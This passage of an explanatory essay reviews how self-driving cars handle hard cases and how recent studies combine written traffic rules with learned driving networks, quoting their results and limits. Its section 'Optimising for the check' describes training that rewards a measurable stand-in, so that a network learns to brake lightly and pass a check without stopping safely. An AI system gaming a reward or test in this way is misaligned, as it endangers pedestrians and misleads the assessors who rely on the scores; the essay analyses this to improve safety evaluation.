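A car can also refer a hard case to a person. Waymo's June 2026 remedy gave remote staff more ability to help a car that has entered a freeway construction zone. Human judgement suits vague terms and new situations, but the car first has to detect that it needs help, and a car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one does not. Even when a car does call for help, there may not be time to wait for an answer.

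California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced new rules in April. Sierra Daily News reports that the rules let local emergency officials close an area to self-driving vehicles, and any already inside must leave. Manufacturers have two minutes to direct their cars away, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Software can hardly misread an order in this form, and the process suits a fire or a flooded district. It is too slow for a rolling roadblock, because a car at 65 miles per hour travels more than two miles in two minutes.

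The remaining fallback is to stop. Stopping is the right response to a school bus, and the Cruise car should have stayed stopped. But stopping on a freeway can be deadly. A driver approaching at 29 metres per second (65 miles per hour) who takes a second to react and brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 82 metres to stop. If a bend hides a stationary robotaxi until the driver is 60 metres away, braking alone won't prevent a crash. So "when in doubt, stop" needs exceptions too. The obvious exception is to pull over, but the Cruise car further injured the pedestrian in San Francisco when it pulled over.

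A company can make the safer choice before a trip begins by keeping its cars off roads they can't handle. Waymo did this in November 2026, when it suspended freeway trips in all its markets. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, this was the second such suspension that year. Anyone can check whether a car has obeyed a rule to stay off freeways, and the main drawback is longer journeys. But school buses and officers directing traffic are mostly on city streets, which a robotaxi service can't avoid.

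## Explicit rules combined with learned driving systems

A rule about pedestrians protects only the people whom the car's software recognises as pedestrians. Even a planner that runs entirely on written rules therefore depends on a neural network for information about its surroundings. Several research groups now let networks do most of the driving as well, and use rules to train the networks or correct their proposals.

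### From sensor readings to predicates

Perception software typically decides whether a predicate is true by estimating the probability of each possible label and then applying a threshold. Suppose a self-driving car travelling at 10 metres per second approaches a person in a light coat, who is bending to pick up a phone 20 metres ahead. The network gives "plastic bag" a probability of 70% and "person" 30%. With a threshold of 50%, the software treats "the object is a bag" as true and "a pedestrian is ahead" as false.

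A planner may have a sensible rule against braking hard for a plastic bag, because the car behind might run into it. If the perception system mistakes a person for a plastic bag, the planner applies the rule correctly and drives into the person, even though the car had room to stop. At about 10 m/s, a car that takes half a second to react and brakes at 8 m/s² needs only about 11 metres.

The mistake came from discarding the 30% chance that the object was a pedestrian. With the invented harm curve used earlier, hitting a pedestrian at 10 metres per second has a harm of 0.23, so the risk is 0.3 times 0.23, or about 0.07. That is about 7,000 times the ceiling of one in 100,000 that worked best in Geisslinger's simulations, so a planner that kept the probability would have braked. Designers could also reverse the rule, so that the car brakes unless the network is almost certain that the object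 is harmless, but it would then brake hard for more real bags.

Errors add up when a rule has many conditions. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Retrieval Relevance*, built a base of 177 driving rules, 39 of which conclude that one road user endangers another. Those 39 rules average about ten conditions each, all of which must hold for the rule to apply. If software reads each condition correctly 98% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all ten right only about 82% of the time.

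A rule can also be about the right subject without applying to the scene. In one test scene, a vehicle ahead brakes sharply for a pedestrian whom the self-driving car can't see. A keyword search matched the crossing to rules about pedestrians, including one about a person lying in front of a vehicle. With those rules, a language model selected gentle braking. A logic program that checked every condition instead identified a vehicle braking for no visible reason and returned a rule that this may mean something unseen is crossing. With that rule, the model selected hard braking. So a rule can sometimes protect a person the sensors have missed, if its writers thought to include an indirect sign such as another vehicle's braking.

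Liu and colleagues tested the same planner with and without the logic program's findings on 387 scenes. With the findings, its score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 86.2 to 90.3 out of 100. They acknowledge that a missed observation can change which rules apply, but they did not measure how often this happens because they judged the rules' relevance against the same logic program's output.

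### Rules as training feedback

*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained using parts of the British Highway Code. The network takes a camera image, the car's speed and a navigation instruction, and produces throttle and steering commands and a written explanation. It first learned to imitate an automated expert driver from about 20,000 images recorded in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator.

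In a second stage, the network proposed four commands for each image. A program projected the car's movement a short way ahead under each command and ran three checks:

- **Speed.** The program works out a separate speed limit for the road layout, nearby road users, weather and visibility, and the car must stay below the lowest. If these are 13, 9, 11 and 15 metres per second, the limit is 9.
- **Distance.** The program multiplies a basic stopping distance by the largest of several factors for traffic, visibility, road surface and vehicle. If a wet road doubles the distance and fog adds half, the car needs twice the basic distance in wet fog, not three times.
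- **Priority.** If a pedestrian is waiting to cross a road that the car is turning into, for example, or is at a zebra crossing, the car must start to slow down.

A command scored 1 for each check it passed and −1 for each it failed. The program ignored checks that did not apply, averaged the rest, added a small bonus for passes and subtracted a penalty for differing from the expert's command. Training then made higher-scoring commands more likely.

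On about 3,600 test images, the share of checks passed rose from 92.9% after imitation to 97.6% with the best of three training methods. The scores for each check, from −1 (always failed) to 1 (always passed), show where the improvement came from:

| Check | After imitation | After rule feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Distance | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Priority | −1.00 | 1.00 |

The network that passed 92.9% of checks had never slowed down for a pedestrian when the priority check required it. This failure was not apparent from the overall figure because most images did not require the network to slow down. Rule feedback corrected this serious fault, which is the study's best evidence for combining such feedback with imitation. The feedback barely improved results on the distance check, which depends on what the vehicle ahead does as well as on the car's own command.

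The perfect priority score, however, depended on all three checks. When Dagda and colleagues removed the priority check from training, priority violations returned at a rate of 6.1%. Removing only the speed check led to a rate of 5.4%, and removing only the distance check led to 4.4%. They describe the effects on the remaining rules as marginal, but these figures suggest that the network slowed for pedestrians partly because all three checks reward slowing down. The network with the highest pass rate also braked the most when driving straight, 38.7% of the time compared with about 30% for the other two methods.

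The 97.6% pass rate does not measure ethical driving. The test used recorded images, so the network's commands never affected what happened next, and nobody could count collisions. The priority check tests whether the car begins to slow down, so a car that brakes too late and hits the pedestrian could still pass. None of the checks covers how much room the car leaves a cyclist or who bears the risk of an overtaking manoeuvre.

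A second neural network read the predicates from the images in both training and testing. If it misses a pedestrian, the priority check doesn't apply, so the driving network loses no points for ignoring that person in either stage. The results may include a false predicate. Compliance with the speed check on icy roads rose from 43.6% to 100%, but Dagda and colleagues describe recording drives only in clear and rainy weather. The second network may have mistaken wet roads for icy ones, which would have taught the driving network to slow down for ice that wasn't there. That error is fairly harmless, but the test would also count a dangerous error as a success.

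### A pedestrian on a green light

Imitation failed in that study even though the recordings included pedestrian crossings. In *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication*, Sulc (2026) tested what happens when the recordings never show the dangerous situation. The model in this experiment judges drivers' moves rather than driving a car.

In the simulation, a car at a pedestrian crossing can stay put or advance. It may enter the crossing only on green, with no emergency vehicle present and no pedestrian within 3 metres, and it must not stop on the crossing. The model was not given this norm and had to learn which moves are permitted from demonstrations by 300 simulated drivers who all obeyed it. In these demonstrations, pedestrians crossed only on red and drivers never hesitated on green, so about 81 of the 216 situations in which a car could move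 never occurred.

Sulc also supplied one written rule, which forbids a driver from being on the crossing while a pedestrian is on it. The rule is correct but incomplete, because it does not cover someone standing a metre away. The table compares four models on new drivers, half of whom broke the norm. The first model forbids every move that no demonstrator made.

| Model | Caught: pedestrian on crossing | Caught: pedestrian 1–2 m away | Lawful waits wrongly flagged | Situations with no permitted move |
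|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit only observed moves | 100% | 100% | 100% | 81 |
| Learn from demonstrations | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Demonstrations, then rule as a filter | 100% | 0% | 100% | 3 |
| Demonstrations and rule combined | 100% | 29% | 24% | 0 |

The network that learned only from demonstrations never flagged a driver for going through a green light with a pedestrian on the crossing. Every driver at a green light in its training demonstrations had driven on, so it learned to classify driving through a green light as acceptable.

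Adding the written rule as a filter fixed this but left the car with no permitted move in three situations. The filter forbade the car to enter the crossing, and the network already classified waiting as forbidden because no demonstrator had ever waited on green. A real planner in that position would have to break one of its constraints, and the filter does not specify which.

The combined model used the rule during training and kept it as a filter. It also had to satisfy a general principle that some move is always permitted. Because the rule forbade entering, the network learned that waiting was allowed, though nobody had demonstrated waiting. The rule also made the network somewhat more cautious about pedestrians near the crossing, whom the rule doesn't cover. But the network still missed 71% of violations involving these pedestrians, and the results varied widely between runs.

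The filter was essential. When Sulc imposed the general principle only as a training penalty, the network met it in three of five runs by permitting the forbidden move again. The penalty required the network to permit some move but didn't specify which, and the easiest one to permit was the one the demonstrators had made most often.

In this experiment, the demonstrations supplied most of the detail of the norm, including the parts about emergency vehicles and stopping on the crossing. The rule added a prohibition for a case that obedient drivers had never faced, and the general principle supplied the alternative action. A designer who relied on data would have needed recordings of drivers waiting on green for a pedestrian, which are rare, whereas a person can write the rule in one line. However, the scene was tiny, and the model received the light's colour and the pedestrian's distance as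 facts.

### A guard on the final command

A filter can also act on the car's controls. In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026) placed a small program between a trained driving network and the vehicle, without changing the network. The program's five rules cover obstacles on the planned path, speed limits, red lights, pedestrians and steering at speed. Each rule sets a limit on acceleration or steering. If the network's command is within all the limits, the program passes it on. Otherwise, the program replaces it with the nearest command that is within them.

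Acceleration commands run from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full throttle). For a red light, the guard calculates the highest speed from which the car could still stop, √(2*bd*), where *b* is the assumed deceleration and *d* is the distance available. It then subtracts the car's speed and divides by a scaling constant to get the highest command it will allow. Suppose *b* is 4 m/s², the constant is 8 and the car is travelling at 10 m/s. With 20 metres left, the car could stop from 12.6 m/s, so the limit is 0.33. With 5 metres left, it could stop only from 6.3 m/s, so the limit is −0.46. If the network then outputs a throttle command, the car brakes at 46% of full braking instead.

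The obstacle rule uses an RSS-style stopping distance and relies on the camera's labelled detections and on radar, which can detect a solid object without identifying it. In one test scene, the network mistook a painted wall for open road and accelerated, but the guard braked because radar detected the wall. In the earlier example, radar might also have detected the person in the light coat, however the camera's network labelled them. The car would then have braked for the person as an obstacle, but it would not have given way early, because the separate pedestrian rule that requires this applies only to recognised pedestrians.

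Patiño Idarraga and colleagues tested the guard in simulation on 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair have the same hazard on the same road, but one shows objects of a kind the network met in training and the other unfamiliar ones. With the guard, the share of unfamiliar routes completed cleanly rose from 70.7% to 81.3%, while on familiar routes it fell slightly, from 93.3% to 92.3%. They took the figures without the guard from a public leaderboard instead of running the network again, so differences in set-up may account for a little of the gap. They also report how often particular problems occurred:

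| Problem | Routes without guard | Routes with guard |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Collision with a fixed object | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Collision with a vehicle | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Driving too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

The guard prevented about half the collisions with pedestrians, but it caused more delay, and more routes ran out of time. Most people would accept that trade-off in these scenarios, which are full of hazards. On a second benchmark with more familiar situations, the guard reduced the success rate from 99.0% to 94.8%, so it would hinder a fleet that mostly meets ordinary traffic more often than it helped.

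Because the guard only limits commands, it can't supply a good path when the network has planned a bad one. In one scene, the network drove into the oncoming lane, and the guard could only stop the car there. The simulation counted this as running out of time, but on a real road the stopped car might be in the path of oncoming traffic.

The guard also relies on the network's plan, because it considers only objects within a corridor around the planned path. The corridor narrows when the network steers around something, so that the guard doesn't block the manoeuvre. This avoids needless stops behind parked cars, but it may also let the car pass closer to cyclists when overtaking them, and none of the five rules sets a minimum clearance for cyclists.

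### Weighted rules and rules written on the road

Unlike the guard, which sets absolute limits, *SafeAuto* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives its rules weights, so a strong reason can outweigh a weak one. A language model uses observations of the road to propose an action, such as accelerating. A Markov logic network, which is a set of weighted logical formulas, then calculates which action is most probable. Each action's score is *e* (about 2.72) raised to the sum of the weights of the formulas it satisfies.

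Suppose there are only two formulas. "If the light is red, do not accelerate" has a weight of 3, and "if the language model proposes accelerating, accelerate" has a weight of 1. The light is red, and the model proposes accelerating. Stopping satisfies only the first formula and scores *e*³, or 20.1. Accelerating satisfies only the second and scores *e*, or 2.7. The probability of stopping is 20.1 out of 22.8, or 88%, so the program selects stopping instead of the model's proposal.

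The weights express confidence in the rules but not in the predicates, which the program treats as either true or false. If the detector misses the red light, both actions satisfy the first formula because its condition evaluates to false. Accelerating then scores *e*⁴ and stopping *e*³, so the program assigns the dangerous action, accelerating, a probability of 73%, and its output doesn't indicate the detection error.

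Zhang and colleagues took traffic rules from the California Driver Handbook, used a language model to translate them into logic, and tested the system on recorded American driving. The plain model proposed an action that broke a rule 11.6% of the time. Better training on numbers reduced this to 8.4%, and looking up similar past situations reduced it to 5.9%. Adding the rule check reduced it to 4.5%, so most of the improvement came from better learning. The check had almost no effect on the accuracy of the predicted speed and direction. It prompts the language model again with an instruction about what to do, which does not guarantee that the final command will change.

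Of the 35 formulas for these recordings, only ten concern signs and traffic lights. The other 25 favour continuing what the car was doing or following the model's proposal. The system has a predicate for pedestrian-crossing signs, but no formula uses it or mentions pedestrians. A car could therefore follow all of these rules and still run someone over. The weights also need scrutiny, because the program learns them partly from recordings of human drivers and may copy their bad habits.

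*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework Combining Inductive and Deductive Reasoning for Autonomous Driving Planning* (Wei and AbdAlmageed, 2026) addresses the gaps in any fixed list of rules by having a language model write new rules while the car drives. For each scene, the model receives a list of facts, such as the type, distance and speed of every object, and proposes three to six rules. A logic program settles conflicts between them by ranking emergency avoidance first, safety precautions second, and legal compliance and efficiency last. The result is one of nine actions, such as "nudge left" or "yield", and one of six target speeds.

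This decision then feeds into the network that draws the trajectory, shifting the network's internal representation of the plan and adjusting the starting speed in a simple physical model of the car. The network can still change the resulting path, so the decision influences the trajectory but does not strictly constrain it.

On a standard set of recorded drives, Wei and AbdAlmageed's system reduced the share of planned moments that overlapped with another road user to 0.07%, from 0.09% for an earlier planner. On a harder subset with many turns, the share fell from 0.32% to 0.07%. In a separate comparison, adding only the logic or only the physical model raised the rate from 0.09% to 0.11%, while adding both lowered it to 0.08%. These differences are very small. In a simulator where its choices affected what happened next, the system successfully completed 21.8% of routes, which is more than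 the earlier planner's 18.1% but still far too low for a usable car.

The language model takes about a second to write its rules. In the simulator, it refreshed them every 1.5 seconds. A car at 10 metres per second travels 15 metres in that time. If the new rules were faulty, the system kept the old ones. A pedestrian who steps out just after a refresh appears in the list of facts at once, but the language model may not have written a rule that applies to them.

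Writing rules on the spot also loses much of the appeal of written rules. Investigators can read the rules afterwards, but nobody can debate them beforehand, because they don't exist until the car needs them. People can debate the fixed order of priorities, and it is open to challenge because it groups obeying the law with saving time, whereas respondents to the British bus survey generally put the law first.

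### Moral costs in reinforcement learning

Designers can give a learning system a formula for moral cost instead of having it check conditions. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) describes one such system, EthicAR, which stayed behind the cyclist in the test mentioned earlier. EthicAR learns by trial and error in a simulator built from recorded traffic. It earns rewards for making progress, keeping to a desired speed and driving smoothly, and incurs a separate cost for endangering people.

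The cost combines the three principles of Geisslinger and colleagues' planner (total risk, equality and worst harm) in the system's ethical mode, and covers only the car's own risk in its selfish mode. Training maximises the reward minus a multiplier times the amount by which the cost exceeds a limit. The multiplier grows while the cost is above that limit, so the system can't indefinitely make up for danger by driving faster. Since dangerous moments are rare in ordinary traffic, the training program replays them more often than uneventful ones.

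The limit applies to the average total cost, which is weaker than a ceiling on every trajectory. If the limit is 0.01 per trip, a system just meets it when 99 trips have no cost and one has a cost of 1. A planner with a ceiling on every trajectory would reject the dangerous one each time.

The formula for collision probability also underestimates the risk of close passes. To save computing time, the program first checks whether the car would overlap with another road user if both followed their expected paths, and if not, it sets the probability to zero. As written, this gives zero risk for passing a cyclist at 35 centimetres whenever the cyclist is expected to ride straight on, even though the danger of a close pass is that the cyclist might swerve. The ethical part of the cost function would therefore do little to train a system to leave more room.

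The ordinary rewards also contain moral choices. The penalty is 15 points for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, 15 for leaving the road, and 10 for hitting another vehicle. The separate penalty for risk may correct the equal treatment of hitting a person and leaving the road, but someone reading only the description of the ethical principles would not know that it needed correcting.

Li and Okhrin assume that perception is reliable and give the system accurate information about the people around it. They base their forecasts for pedestrians and cyclists on the paths those people actually took, with some random error added. This is reasonable for studying decisions in isolation, but it removes the uncertainty that led to the collision in the plastic-bag example.

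### Optimising for the check

Suppose a regulator tests two cars in 100 scenes where a pedestrian is about to cross, and a car passes a scene if it begins to slow down. One car brakes firmly and stops in 95 scenes but fails to react in the other five. The second brakes lightly in all 100 scenes but stops in only 60. The first car scores 95% and the second 100%, so training a network on this check will favour the second car's behaviour.

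This can happen whenever training rewards a measurable stand-in for what people want, because training reinforces whatever raises the score, even if nobody cheats. The rule's writers wanted the pedestrian to cross safely, and slowing down only makes that probable. Dagda and colleagues' training limits such behaviour by penalising departures from the expert's command, but the penalty was a weak safeguard here because the expert's example had produced a network that never slowed for pedestrians.

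A more detailed check makes this less likely. The program could require the car to stop before the crossing, or keep checking the scene until the pedestrian reaches the other side. But each added condition introduces another predicate that the software can evaluate incorrectly, and the check still covers only what its writers thought of.

The guard of Patiño Idarraga and colleagues is less exposed to gaming, because the network never trained with it and so could not learn to satisfy its rules without driving more safely. This favours using a rule as a guard or a test before using it as a reward. Once a rule has shaped the training, a high score on that rule is weak evidence of safety. An assessor would need other evidence, such as collisions in a simulator that responds to the car, with the predicates computed by different software from that used in training. Even that test loses its value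 if the company keeps adjusting the network until it passes.

Combining rules with learning eases two of the problems with written rules. A network gives the car some behaviour in situations that no rule mentions, and Sulc's experiment shows that a rule can influence neighbouring cases that its writer left out. The combination can also make rigid thresholds gradual. For instance, the guard restricts the car less when it is unsure that a light is red. This avoids needless emergency stops, but the car may brake too gently when the light really is red.

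Adding a learned system does not make the rules easier to choose, and it can make a poor choice harder to detect. A planner that runs only on written rules and has none about cyclists will drive badly around them from the start, and its engineers will see the problem. In a hybrid, a network trained on human driving will usually leave a cyclist some room, so the missing rule may go unnoticed until the car encounters a cyclist unlike those in the training data.
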